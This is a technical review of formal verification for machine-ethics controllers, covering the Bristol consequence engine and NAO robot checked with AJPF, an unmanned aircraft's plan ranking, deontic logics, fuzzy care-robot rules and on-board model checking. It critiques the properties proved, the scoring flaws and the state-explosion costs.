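The hand argument is about the filter as written on paper, while AJPF checked the Java code that is supposed to implement it. The fault that Dennis corrected on 30 September shows why this difference matters. An engine that filtered for people and then stopped would sometimes select an action that put the robot in the hole when a completely safe one was available, and AJPF would have returned that case as a counterexample to the property about the robot. The paper prints the properties only for a₁. The other three actions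 should behave the same way because the filter treats all four alike, but this conclusion comes from reasoning about the filter rather than checking the code.

The printed properties do not quite establish Dennis and colleagues' conclusion that the engine captured the order of priorities they intended. A faulty engine could satisfy them even if it skipped the pass for robots whenever every remaining action harms a person. In the worked example, that engine would keep both "straight ahead" and "turn right", and the robot might drive into the hole needlessly. The property about the robot would still hold, because each of the other three actions involves a fall or a collision for the person, and the property about people would hold too. To catch this fault, the researchers would need a property that compares totals, under which the engine selects an action only if no other action is better for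 people and none that is equally good for people is better for the robot. They could have checked this with the same tool if the engine had also stored its totals as beliefs.

In a November 2014 project post, Dennis and colleagues called the work "only preliminary" and the scenario for this check "very abstract", which seems right.

### Three collisions outweigh a fall

The change to summed severities has a consequence that Dennis and colleagues do not mention. Suppose the robot must choose between bumping into three people, who are shaken but safe, and touching nobody while one person falls into the hole.

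| Action | Predicted outcomes for people | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Step in | Three collisions | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| Keep away | One fall | 10 |

The engine selects "keep away", and the person falls into the hole. This violates the property about people, because the person would not have fallen if the engine had selected the alternative.

Neither check could have found this case. The grid has only two people, whose collisions add up to 8 at most. In the isolated check, each outcome could occur only once per action, so collisions never added more than 4 to the total for people. The proof is correct for the inputs that the environment supplied. But Dennis and colleagues introduced the sum partly so that the engine could count several people, and the proof does not cover cases where two or more people suffer the same outcome.

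Under the if-then rule, the scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall only ranked the two outcomes. Once the engine adds scores together, they also make one fall as bad as two and a half collisions. A designer who still thought of the scores as a ranking would have chosen that ratio by accident. Scores of 1 and 2 would keep the same ranking but make one fall as bad as two collisions. Such a trade-off might be defensible, particularly if the collisions were violent, but the designer ought to choose it deliberately.

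There are at least two ways to repair the engine. With *n* people, the designer can score a fall at more than 4*n*, so that colliding with everybody still counts for less than letting one person fall. This requires knowing the largest possible *n* in advance. Alternatively, the engine can count falls and collisions separately instead of adding their scores, choosing the actions with the fewest falls and using the number of collisions only to break ties. This engine would still prefer saving one person to saving nobody, which was the reason for adding the scores, and it would satisfy the property about people for any number of people.

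Model checking could have found the flaw with a smaller search in a different environment. If the environment offered only two actions but allowed each outcome for people to occur up to three times, there would be 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 possibilities per action and 64² = 4,096 combinations altogether, a sixteenth of the number that AJPF explored.

### The limits that the team states

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses, including that the simulator looks only one action ahead. The engine therefore cannot detect that a harmless move may lead to a position from which every later move is harmful. On the grid, for example, moving to the far corner hurts nobody, and the engine correctly gives it the best available score, but the move puts the second person out of reach. If the engine had looked two moves ahead, it might have waited or chosen another route. As with the robot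 that dithered between Ann and Ben, somebody can still fall in even when every choice is the least harmful one available.

The engine also gives an outcome the same severity in every context. The team expects this to be too simple for robots in people's homes, where a duty to report something may conflict with someone's privacy. The ranking always puts people before robots, so the engine would let the robot be destroyed to avoid moving slightly too close to somebody, even if the designers would find that absurd.

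A robot with this engine can perform only as well as its simulator. In the isolated check, the predictions were arbitrary combinations of outcomes, so the proof provides no evidence about any real simulator. The engine had so far controlled only a robot on a grid. Dennis and colleagues proposed connecting it next to physical robots, through the widely used Robot Operating System, to find out how proofs and experiments could support each other.

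## What was proved about the controller of a working robot?

In 2015, AJPF checked a Java rewrite of the consequence engine, not the Python code that ran on the Bristol robots. The team concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model of ethical code when it is mixed in with the rest of a robot's Python program. For their next robot, they wrote the ethical rules separately, in a restricted style of Python that software could translate automatically for AJPF.

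Bremner and colleagues, again including Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, published the work in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in March 2019. They believe they built the first formally verified ethical robot, though they add in a footnote that they demonstrated it "in a simple laboratory test scenario". Dennis's 2023 slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, list the work under the heading "Linking verified version to the actual robot", which fairly describes what was new.

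### Four modules

The robot is a NAO, the same small humanoid that Vanderelst and Winfield had used. Its ordinary controller has three levels. The top level sets goals, the middle one breaks a goal into tasks, and the bottom one turns a task into movements. The ethical layer sits between the middle and bottom levels, where it receives the tasks the controller proposes and passes one of them on. In the experiments, a task is a place in the arena to walk to.

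Inside the layer, a simulation module predicts how each task will turn out. It uses much the same straight-line model as the earlier NAO, except that it guesses the person's destination from their direction of travel instead of their gaze. For each task, it reports five numbers:

- how far from danger the person ends up
- how far from danger the robot ends up
- how far the robot ends up from its objective
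- how long the robot would wait at an interception point before the person arrived
- how far the robot has to walk

The ethical decision module, a small BDI agent, compares the tasks using these numbers. It starts with only the controller's own proposals, which in the experiments are "go to A" and "go to B". If the person would end up too close to danger under every proposal, the agent adds a belief that it needs other options, and this belief triggers a rule that starts the planner module. The planner extends the person's path forward and picks three points on it. One is the earliest point the robot can reach in time, and the other two are evenly spaced further along. The simulation module then tests these points as well, and the decision module chooses from all five tasks.

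A layer that could only veto the controller's proposals could not follow the part of Asimov's first law that forbids a robot to let someone come to harm "through inaction". The planner makes this possible, though Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that its way of generating plans does not generalise well. They suggest that a machine-learning method could search for good plans instead, but note that it would need a single overall score to optimise, which their new decision module no longer has.

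The fourth module is a data recorder, which the team calls an ethical black box after the flight recorders in aircraft. It stores the robots' positions, the tasks considered, the five numbers for each task, the agent's beliefs, the rule it ran and the result of each comparison. Every entry has a time stamp, so an investigator can reconstruct a decision.

### Rules in place of a score

The earlier NAO gave each option a single score, using the formula that Vanderelst and Winfield used. If the person was in danger, the score was the person's safety value. If the person was safe, the score was the robot's own safety value minus 0.75, plus 1 if the robot obeyed an order or minus 1 if it disobeyed. Obeying an order to stand at the dangerous table scores about 0.33, and so does leaving the person about 18 centimetres from that table, so someone who finds 0.33 in a log cannot tell which outcome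 it stands for.

A score of this sort is also hard to model check, because it can take infinitely many values and a model checker needs a finite number of cases to search. Bremner and colleagues concede that a single score is quicker to compute and easier to tune. They gave it up so that people could follow the robot's reasoning and AJPF could check it.

They wrote the replacement rules using BDIPython, a library they built for programming BDI agents in Python. Roboticists already use Python, few of them know the specialised agent languages, and joining programs in two languages creates new opportunities for mistakes. To decide which of two tasks is better, the program works down a list of questions and stops at the first one that separates them:

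1. Which task leaves the person further from danger? (Asimov's first law)
2. Which task brings the robot closer to the place where a person has ordered it to go? (second law)
3. Which task leaves the robot further from danger? (third law)
4. If the person is close to danger, which task involves the shorter walk? If not, which one gives the robot the longer wait at the interception point?

The team added the last question. A long wait gives a margin for errors in the predicted path and travel times, and a short walk makes the NAO less likely to fall over. The agent adopts a task only if it beats every other available task. This priority ordering removes the flaw in the earlier formula, which could leave the person a third of a metre from danger to spare the robot.

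The first three questions use thresholds, so that a small change in the tracking data is less likely to change the robot's choice. In most of the experiments, the threshold for the person was 1.5 metres from danger. Two tasks that both keep the person further away than that count as equally good for the person, and the program moves on to the second question. If *d(t)* is the person's predicted final distance from danger under task *t*, the comparison amounts to capping this distance at 1.5 metres:

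capped(t) = min(d(t), 1.5)

t is better than u for the person if capped(t) > capped(u)

Distances of 1.6 and 2.4 metres therefore count as equally good, while 1.2 metres is better than 0.9. The same rule applies to the robot's own distance from danger. For the second question, a smaller distance is better, and anywhere within 0.5 metres of the objective counts as having arrived.

Choosing the thresholds is itself an ethical decision. Bremner and colleagues note that a higher threshold for the robot's own danger makes it more inclined to protect itself. The thresholds also prevent small differences from deciding the robot's choice only when both tasks are good enough. If both tasks leave the person within 1.5 metres of danger, a difference of one centimetre decides which one the robot chooses, regardless of its orders or what happens to it. The rules have no equivalent of the 0.2 margin that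 the earlier NAO needed before it changed course.

### Five demonstrations

The team tested the controller in the arena used for the earlier NAO, with a dangerous object A and a safe object B. A second NAO again played the person. The danger zone extended 1 metre from object A, and the 1.5-metre threshold left another half metre for errors in the simulation. The ethical robot walked at about 0.04 metres per second, twice as fast as the person.

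| Demonstration | Person | Robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | A, with no order | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stands still | A, on the person's order | Went to A |
| Save human | Walks towards A | B, with no order | Blocked the person, then went to B |
| Save human and obey | Walks towards A | A, on the person's order | Blocked the person, then went to A |
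| Save human with the fourth question | Walks towards A | B, with no order | Blocked the person closer to A, then went to B |

In the third demonstration, going to A, going to B or standing at the furthest interception point would have left the person less than 1.5 metres from danger, so the robot had to choose between the two nearer points. It chose the nearest because that kept it further from danger, although still closer than its own threshold allowed. Its predictions of travel time were inaccurate, and it approached the person from the side instead of waiting in their path. The ethical layer re-evaluated the options about once a second and kept moving the target point to make up for the errors, so the robot still got close enough to stop the person.

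For the fifth demonstration, the team switched on the fourth question. They also shrank the danger zone to 0.5 metres and lowered both danger thresholds to 1 metre, because the arena was otherwise too small for the question to affect the robot's choice. The two nearer interception points now kept both robots far enough from danger, so they tied on safety, and the robot chose the second because it allowed a longer wait. This time it met the person on their path. Bremner and colleagues attribute this to the longer wait and the frequent replanning. The lower thresholds also contributed, since under the old ones the program would have chosen the nearest point before reaching the question about waiting.

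The explanations of these choices come directly from the data recorder, which is good evidence that the recorder works. The demonstrations are weaker evidence of reliability, because the team describes only one trial of each, which they call representative of several, and gives no success rates. No trial put two people at risk, the situation in which both earlier robots had dithered.

### What AJPF received

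AJPF runs Java programs, but the robot's rules were in Python, so the team wrote a parser that reads a BDIPython agent and builds a matching Java data structure. They also wrote a Java version of the agent's *reasoning cycle*, the loop in which it updates its beliefs, reviews its goals, picks a rule and carries it out. The parser only works on agents written in a narrow style. The body of a rule must be a plain list of steps, with no loops or branches. The condition for using a rule can only combine beliefs, goals and comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". A comparison must be written as a series of "if" statements.

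AJPF usually checks the code that the agent will run in operation, an advantage that Luckcuck and colleagues emphasise, but here it checked a Java translation of the Python code. Python has no official mathematical definition of what its programs do, so the team could not prove that the Java version always behaves like the original. They admit that they accepted AJPF's slowness without getting its usual benefit. They recommend building a model checker that works directly on Python, or running the rules in Jython, a version of Python for the Java virtual machine. The translation is still a large improvement on rewriting the engine by hand, because a programmer who changes the rules can translate them again automatically. The MCAPL repository includes the verification software for BDIPython.

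The parser translated only the rules and the comparisons they use. The rest of the Python program, including the simulator, the planner and the code that measures distances, counts as part of the outside world, and the verification environment has to stand in for it. The environment cannot supply every possible distance, but it does not need to, because the rules use only the results of comparisons. It therefore supplies those results directly. With two tasks, the free inputs are:

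- whether the agent believes that the person is close to danger (two possibilities)
- which task is better for the person, which gets the robot closer to its objective, and which is safer for the robot (three possibilities each, since the tasks may tie)
- which task involves the shorter walk, and which allows the longer wait (two possibilities each, since the team assumed that these never tie)

That makes 2 × 3³ × 2² = 216 combinations, which are easy to search. The drawback is that AJPF does not work with distances.

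### Three properties

The team checked the rules for the case in which a person has given the robot an order. They wrote one property for each of Asimov's laws. If the agent has adopted task 1 when task 2 was also available, then:

- *Safety.* Task 2 is not better for the person.
- *Obedience.* If task 2 would bring the robot closer to where the person ordered it to go, then task 1 is better for the person.
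- *Self-protection.* If task 2 would be safer for the robot, then task 1 is better for the person or brings the robot closer to where the person ordered it to go.

In all three, "better" takes the thresholds into account. The safety property therefore allows the robot to choose a task that leaves the person 1.6 metres from danger over one that would leave them 2.4 metres away.

The properties follow from the list of questions. The agent adopts task 1 over task 2 only if task 1 does better on the first question where the two differ. If that is the question about the person, all three properties hold. If it is a later question, the tasks are equally good for the person, so task 2 is not better. Task 2 can then do better only on questions further down the list. It cannot get the robot closer to its objective unless task 1 is better for the person, and it cannot be safer for the robot unless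 task 1 does better on one of the first two questions.

As with the consequence engine, AJPF checks the code that is meant to implement this list. For example, if a programmer had put the "if" statement about orders before the one about the person, AJPF would have found a counterexample to the safety property.

Some formulas printed in the repository manuscript do not match their explanations. The definition of the threshold comparison ranks the task that leaves the person closer to danger as better, the safety formula has its two tasks the wrong way round, and the self-protection formula swaps danger to the person with danger to the robot. These are probably misprints, because the main text and the supplement by Bremner and colleagues give the same intended meaning for the comparison. A correct program would violate the printed safety formula whenever it chose the task that was better for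 the person. It would satisfy the printed self-protection formula, but only because the formula's "if" part could never be true. The files Bremner and colleagues deposited in the University of Liverpool's data catalogue should show which formulas AJPF checked.

If the robot's Python code had contained the same mistake as the reversed definition, the robot would have preferred tasks that brought people closer to danger. AJPF would still have proved all three properties, because it takes the results of the distance comparisons as inputs and does not check them. The evidence that the code ranked distances correctly comes from the demonstrations, in which the robot blocked the person. A reader of the recorder's logs could also have caught a reversal, because the logs contain both the distances and the results of comparing them.

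### What a third task cost

The team ran the checks on a four-core iMac with 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Tasks | Verification environment | States | Time for each property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Every combination | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds | All three proved |
| 3 | Every combination | Unknown | Stopped after a week | None |
| 3 | Constrained | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours | All three proved |

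Adding a third task caused a state explosion. Two tasks form one pair to compare, but three tasks form three pairs, and the results for each pair vary independently, so the 216 combinations become 2 × (3³ × 2²)³ = 2,519,424. Even after the team ruled out many of these, the third task multiplied the number of states by about 1,400 and the running time by more than 5,000.

*Model Checking of vGOAL (2024)*, a paper on verifying programs in another agent language, notes that MCAPL explores the whole state space again for every property. The three proofs for three tasks therefore took almost nine days of computing in total.

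The approach also scales worse than the one from 2015. In the 2015 work, the environment described every action separately, so each extra action multiplied the number of combinations by 16. The environment now describes every pair of tasks, so a fourth task would add three pairs and multiply the number of combinations by more than a million.

### When no task wins

An agent that never adopted a task would satisfy all three properties, since each applies only after the agent has adopted something. The team therefore added a fourth property, that the agent eventually adopts one of its tasks. With three tasks and every combination of inputs allowed, AJPF quickly found a counterexample. Proving a property requires checking every run, which AJPF had failed to finish in a week for this environment, but here it could stop at the first run that violated the property.

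The fault was in the environment, which chose the result for each pair of tasks independently. It could therefore report that task 1 is better for the person than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No task is then better than both of the others, so the agent adopts none. Real distances cannot produce such a cycle, so the robot would never receive that input.

The team built a constrained environment that assumes every individual comparison is *transitive*, so if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, then task 1 beats task 3. It also assumes that the overall ranking, which combines all the questions, is transitive and never has two tasks each beating the other. Under these assumptions, AJPF proved in about three days that the agent always adopts a task. The three-task results in the table also come from this environment.

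A runtime monitor could check such assumptions, but simple reasoning about distances covers most of this case. Capped distances are still numbers, so if the first is larger than the second and the second is larger than the third, the first is larger than the third. Ties carry over in the same way, so a task that beats one of two tied tasks also beats the other. (This leaves aside distances exactly equal to the threshold, which the printed definition handles slightly differently.) The full list of questions then works like alphabetical order, where a later letter counts only if all the earlier ones match, so the ranking of tasks cannot form a circle. Bremner and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their supplement by going through the cases one at a time.

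The fixed threshold for ties matters. If the program had instead treated two tasks as tied whenever they left the person at distances within 20 centimetres of each other, then among three tasks that left the person 1.0, 1.15 and 1.3 metres from danger, the first would tie with the second and the second with the third, but the first would not tie with the third.

| Pair | Comparison for the person | Closer to the ordered place | Winner |
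|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (1.0 m) and task 2 (1.15 m) | Tie | Task 1 | Task 1 |
| Task 2 (1.15 m) and task 3 (1.3 m) | Tie | Task 2 | Task 2 |
| Task 1 (1.0 m) and task 3 (1.3 m) | Task 3 is better | Not considered | Task 3 |

Every task loses to another, so a robot with this rule would adopt none of them while the person kept walking. The team needed their second assumption to exclude this case, because each column of comparisons is transitive by itself and therefore satisfies the first.

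The second assumption is more suspect than the first, because it concerns a ranking that the program itself is supposed to produce. If that ranking is consistent, it follows almost directly that one task comes out on top. AJPF's proof of the fourth property therefore mostly confirms that the selection code finds the top task when there is one, and the argument that there always is one rests on the supplement. The environment could instead have supplied a complete ranking of the tasks for each question, with ties allowed for the first three questions. Three tasks have 13 possible rankings with ties and 6 without, which gives 2 × 13³ × 6² = 158,184 combinations, about a sixteenth of the original number. The rankings could not have contained circles, and the team would not have had to assume anything about the program's own output.

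The assumption about ties in walking and waiting is a smaller gap. The team assumed that no two tasks ever have the same value on any measure, and they list removing this assumption as future work. Equal distances from danger cause no problem, because the program moves on to the next question. But if the two best tasks tied on every question, neither would beat the other, and the robot would adopt no task.

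Bremner and colleagues say that checking three tasks is sufficient because the planner adds three. But the planner adds them to the controller's two, and the robot compared five tasks when it set out to rescue the person. Five tasks form ten pairs, with about 4 × 10²⁰ combinations, far more than AJPF could search. The conclusion is still reasonable. The first three properties concern only two tasks at a time, so the argument from the list of questions covers any number of tasks. For the fourth property, when every pair has a winner, any circle among five tasks contains a circle of three. This argument assumes that the code treats every pair alike, which the "if" statements appear to do.

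The verified rules also differ slightly from the ones that ran in each demonstration. AJPF checked a version with all four questions. The team had switched off the fourth question in the first four demonstrations, and in the fifth demonstration the robot skipped the second question, about orders, because nobody gave one. Leaving out a question does not invalidate the reasoning about the others, but AJPF did not check the shorter versions.

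## What other systems and methods have been tried?

Before the consequence engine and the NAO, the Liverpool group verified an unmanned aircraft's agent, which uses no simulator. A route planner gives the agent a few plans, each with a list of the ethical concerns it may violate, and the agent picks the least bad plan. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe this method as a way to handle emergencies that nobody wrote a plan for.

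### An aircraft agent that ranks plans

In normal flight the agent follows ready-made plans. The group had verified these against the Rules of the Air and assumes they are ethical. The agent turns to the planner only when it has no applicable plans left or has tried its plans without success. Dennis and Fisher explain that emergencies may call for techniques such as planning or learning, which are hard to verify. The group therefore verified the part that chooses between plans and left the planner outside the proof. They wrote the plans and their labels by hand for each scenario rather than building a general planner.

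To choose, the agent needs an ethical policy, which *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines as a finite set of ranked principles, with ties allowed. The aircraft's general policy puts people first, then animals, then the aircraft, then other property. For each phase of flight, the policy is refined into specific concerns with numbered ranks, where a higher number means a worse violation. The concerns depend on the phase because moving ten metres to the left may be harmless in the air and dangerous on the ground.

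The agent compares two plans by counting the concerns that each violates at every rank. It finds the highest rank at which the counts differ and prefers the plan with fewer violations there. If the counts never differ, the plans are equally ethical. (The printed definition needs some repair, since its first condition asks for a concern that outranks every concern in its own set, but the examples make the intended rule clear.)

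In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three unsafe ones.

| Landing site | People (5) | Critical infrastructure (4) | Objects on the ground (3) | Low-flying rule (2) | Own aircraft (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | – | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Field with people | Violated | – | – | Violated | – |
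| Empty public road | – | Violated | – | Violated | – |

The field with people is worse than both other sites at rank 5. The power lines and the road tie at rank 4, and the road is better at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

If the road were blocked, the aircraft agent would choose the power lines. An agent that added up the ranks would choose the field with people, which totals 7 against 10 for the power lines. Because the aircraft agent does not add ranks, it avoids the fault in the later consequence engine, whose sums let three collisions outweigh a fall. But it records only whether a plan may violate a concern, so a field with one person counts the same as a field with fifty, and a remote risk of hitting someone counts the same as a near certainty.

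Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump use the same rule in *Formal Raising*, their paper on building ethical properties into AI systems. They demonstrate it with a short C program that assigns protecting life priority 100, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. When an attacker asks where somebody is, the program selects a lie over a truthful answer that endangers the person, even though it has no written exception for such lies. When two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that the policy does not decide between them, whereas the NAO's rules break such ties by walking distance or waiting time.

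The program also has "hard" rules, which it applies before comparing priorities. Non-discrimination is the only hard rule in the printed table. The program will therefore choose an action that endangers a life over one that discriminates, even though protecting life has the highest priority number. Drechsler and Plump test the hard rule only against a minor inconvenience, so their example does not show this result.

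### What the check of the aircraft agent covers

For verification, Dennis and colleagues used a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air tell the agent to turn right, and it does, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

- turn left, which violates the rule about turning right (rank 2)
- return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4)
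- make an emergency landing, which risks hitting an aircraft (4) and objects on the ground (3), and violates the 500-feet rule (2)

The agent turns left, the intruder matches the turn, and the agent returns to base. AJPF explored every case in which the intruder appeared or disappeared and the plans worked or failed. For each of four concerns, the team proved that if the chosen plan violates the concern, every plan the agent has not yet tried violates that concern or one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

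The four properties rule out only four of the six possible orders of the three plans. An agent that turned left and then made the emergency landing would still satisfy all four, because the only plan left untried at that point is the return to base, which also risks hitting an aircraft. But that agent would endanger objects on the ground for no reason. The four properties establish only that the agent never accepts a more serious kind of violation than it has to. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind could establish that it always picks the most ethical option.

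The team called this work preliminary and did not establish how it would scale. An extended version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), says that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". According to the survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), verifying four properties for that version took four days. The survey adds that an aircraft's circumstances and permitted policies change in flight, and that model checkers cannot keep up in real time.

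### Logics with a word for "ought"

The properties so far describe what an agent does or believes, not what it *ought* to do. The operator □ cannot express obligation, because "always p" implies that p is true, whereas people and machines sometimes fail to do what they ought to. *Deontic logic* adds separate operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. A prohibition on doing something is the same as an obligation not to do it. Researchers often combine these operators with "always" and "eventually". *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) does this to state rules for a study that uses people's financial data.

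*Formal Raising* describes two recent examples. Priya and Rao (2025) state fairness and explainability as obligations over time, then use automated theorem proving to check them for a loan-prediction system and for COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Ghosh and Smith (2026) return to the unmanned aircraft. They sort its actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden, and use model checking to examine what happens when the surroundings change or other agents are present. The Liverpool agent has no equivalent of a forbidden action, since it will violate any concern if the alternatives are worse.

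Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, derive an agent's obligations from the numerical values of possible futures, rather than having someone decide which actions are obligatory. They use a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, which assigns a value to every possible future. One action beats another if it is at least as good whatever everyone else does, and better in some case. An action is optimal if no other action beats it, and the agent ought to ensure every outcome that all its optimal actions guarantee.

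The robot near the hole shows how this works. Suppose it does not know whether the person will turn aside when it steps in or dodge round it and fall. With the usual scores as negative values, the possible futures are:

| Robot's action | If the person would turn aside | If the person would dodge |
|---|---|---|
| Step in | −4 | −10 |
| Carry on | −10 | −10 |

Stepping in is never worse than not stepping in and is sometimes better, so the robot ought to step in. It has no obligation to keep the person out of the hole, because none of its actions guarantees that. Suppose that a person who dodges also gets bumped, which makes the top right value −14. Each action is then worse than the other in some case, so the robot is no longer obliged to step in. This holds even if hardly anyone ever dodges, because the logic does not take into account how likely each case is. A consequence engine would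 predict one reaction and act on it, which is riskier but produces a rescue.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built the first model checker for this logic and ran it on a highway-driving controller from the literature. Unlike AJPF, their checker determines whether a system has a given obligation, which the system may still fail to meet. The approach is most useful for examining the rules themselves. When they formalized part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for self-driving cars, they derived that the rules permit a car to facilitate an accident, which a proof that a car obeys the rules would not have revealed.

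### Turning conflicting rules into one provable rule

Ordinary verification tools prove that a property always holds, so they are awkward to use on moral rules that have to give way to one another. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, rewrite such rules so that an agent can always obey the result. They start from a ranking of moral values and a set of rules, each of which limits the values a variable may take in a given situation. Given two rules, the agent must obey the higher one whenever it applies. It must also obey the lower one whenever that applies, unless both apply and no value of the variable satisfies both.

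The simplest case is a traffic light at a crossroads. Prudence requires it to be amber or red whenever the light on the other road is green or amber. Urgency requires it to be green all the time, because its road has priority. When prudence is ranked above urgency, the combined rule is that the light is amber or red while the other light is green or amber, and green otherwise.

In their other case, agent C has to tell A and B why it cannot attend a meeting. It must not give either a reason that would hurt them, and it must be honest when possible. Bonnet and colleagues work out the permitted answers to A, and the same procedure gives the answers to B.

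| C's true reason | What C may tell A | What C may tell B |
|---|---|---|
| It is seeing A's wife | That it is ill, or that it had the accident | That it is seeing A's wife |
| It is ill | That it is ill | That it is ill |
| A runs meetings badly | That it is ill, or that it had the accident | That A runs meetings badly |
| It had an accident in B's car | That it had the accident | Any of the other three reasons |

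Only the column for A looks sensible. In the column for B, news of the affair does not hurt B, so honesty applies and C has to tell B about it. If C has damaged B's car, it may even invent the affair as an excuse. The rules depend only on whether an answer hurts the person who hears it, and a proof that C obeys them would still be valid.

Bonnet and colleagues intend these properties for GDT4MAS, a method that breaks an agent's goals into a tree and generates many small statements for a theorem prover. The prover works on these statements instead of visiting every state, so the method avoids state explosion and can handle variables with unlimited ranges. Its weakness is that a failed proof attempt does not show whether the property is false or the prover just did not find the proof, whereas a model checker returns a counterexample. Bonnet and colleagues also criticise the Liverpool work on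 the consequence engine for covering only the moment of choosing between actions. They derive properties that apply to an agent's behaviour at all times, but do not report a proof for a finished agent.

### Checking a care robot's rules against experts

A care robot whose patient refuses medicine has to judge the degree of risk rather than simulate a collision or a fall into a hole. Abeer Dyoub and Francesca Lisi, in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), use *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The robot rates the severity of the patient's illness and the patient's mental condition, each from 0 to 10. Rules written by experts turn these ratings into a low, medium or high risk of physical harm, and the robot then accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again at once.

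To check the rules, Dyoub and Lisi split six of them into twelve simpler ones and drew these as a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move from conditions to conclusions. They then traced which conclusions the net can reach and found no missing rules, contradictions, circular reasoning or duplicates. This shows that the rules are structurally sound, which is much weaker than showing that the robot picks the least harmful action. The rules would still pass these checks if the responses to low and high risk were swapped.

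The model was also compared with a reference that domain experts had helped to write. The reference included the long-term consequences of skipping the medicine, which the robot's rules had left out. AJPF could not have found this omission, because a model checker works only with the factors it is given.

After adding the missing factor, they tested two cases. Each rule has a certainty, and the truth of its conclusion is the truth of its weakest condition multiplied by that certainty. In the first case, the patient was severely ill to degree 0.9 and in a bad mental state to degree 0.8. The rule had certainty 0.9, so the risk was high to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The experts required more than 0.7, so this case passed. In the second case, the robot's decision to try again later should also have held to a degree above 0.7, but it reached only 0.64.

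Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the model still contains errors. The calculation seems to leave out the certainty of the last rule, 0.8; including it would lower the result to about 0.51. This chain of two rules could not meet the threshold for any patient, because even if every input were true to degree 1, it would yield only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The fault therefore lies in the certainties that the experts chose or in the threshold. So far the team has programmed only the part that estimates risk, and no robot has used the full model.

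### Running a model checker on the robot

All these checks take place before the machine starts operating. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot that plans with a very small model checker on board. When the laser scanner detects an obstacle, the robot builds a model with 15 states, which represent the turns and straight stretches available to it. The checker then tries to prove that no safe route leads to open space. If such a route exists, the proof fails and the checker returns the route as a counterexample, which the robot then follows.

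They compared this robot with one that only turned away from the nearest obstacle, running each 45 times from inside a dead end. The planning robot took significantly shorter routes. It had no collisions and the simpler robot had three, but that difference could easily be chance on its own. In two five-minute runs in a larger arena, the simpler robot collided at least six times and the planning robot never did. Planning in the dead end took 10.1 milliseconds on average, against a limit of 100, and the search used at most 372 bytes of memory on a cheap Raspberry Pi computer.

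The plans can be up to four steps long, whereas the Bristol engine looked only one action ahead. But the method assumes that nothing in the surroundings moves, so it cannot handle the person walking towards the hole. Chandler and colleagues also prove informally that no obstacle can enter a safety zone around the robot while it drives straight, provided the robot watches a strip as wide as that zone. The proof does not cover the robot they tested, which watched a narrower strip so that it could fit through gaps.

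The robot has no ethical rules, and adding some would take more than redefining "safe". Its search stops at any route that meets a yes-or-no condition, but an ethical layer has to choose even when every route does some harm. The robot could search repeatedly, first for a route that violates no ethical concern, then for one that violates only the least serious concern, and so on up the ranking. It would have time for this because its model has 15 states and a search takes milliseconds.

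The methods differ in what they leave to somebody else:

| System | What it takes as given | What the check establishes | Where the predictions come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft agent | Ranked concerns | The chosen plan's worst violation is no worse than necessary | Labels from a planner, written by hand |
| Driving obligations | A value for every possible future | Which obligations the system has | A model of the car and traffic |
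| Meeting agent | Moral rules and a ranking of values | Which answers obey the ranking | None; the rules limit what the agent says |
| Care robot | Experts' rules and certainties | The rules are consistent and match a reference | Experts' rules about risk |
| Formal Raising | Properties and priorities | Which action the priorities favour | Yes/no descriptions supplied with each action |
| On-board planner | A fixed definition of a safe route | A safe route exists in the current model | A laser scan and simple geometry |

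Of these other systems, only the on-board planner bases its predictions on sensor data, and it is the only one without an ethical ranking. The Bristol robots and the NAO remain unusual in having both sensor-based predictions and an ethical ranking.

### Is model checking the right tool?

The aircraft agent, the NAO and the Formal Raising program choose between options using a priority ordering. A short argument shows that this method finds a best option in any finite list.

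1. Write each option as a row of counts, with the most serious concern first. The three landing sites become (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) for the power lines, (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) for the people and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) for the road.
2. Compare two rows at the first place where they differ, and prefer the smaller number. Either one row is better or the rows are identical.
3. As with the NAO's ranking of tasks, if one row is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
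4. Go through the list and keep the better option at each step. If the kept option survives a comparison, it is at least as good as the newcomer. If the newcomer replaces it, then by step 3 the newcomer is also at least as good as everything before it. The option left at the end is therefore at least as good as all the others.

The argument covers three options or three million. AJPF needed about three days per property to check three tasks for the NAO.

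Still, this argument is about the method, and a programmer can implement the method wrongly. AJPF can catch such mistakes, but only for the number of options in the check. For example, a program that read only the first three plans in its list would pass every check with three plans, but could miss the best plan when a planner supplied five.

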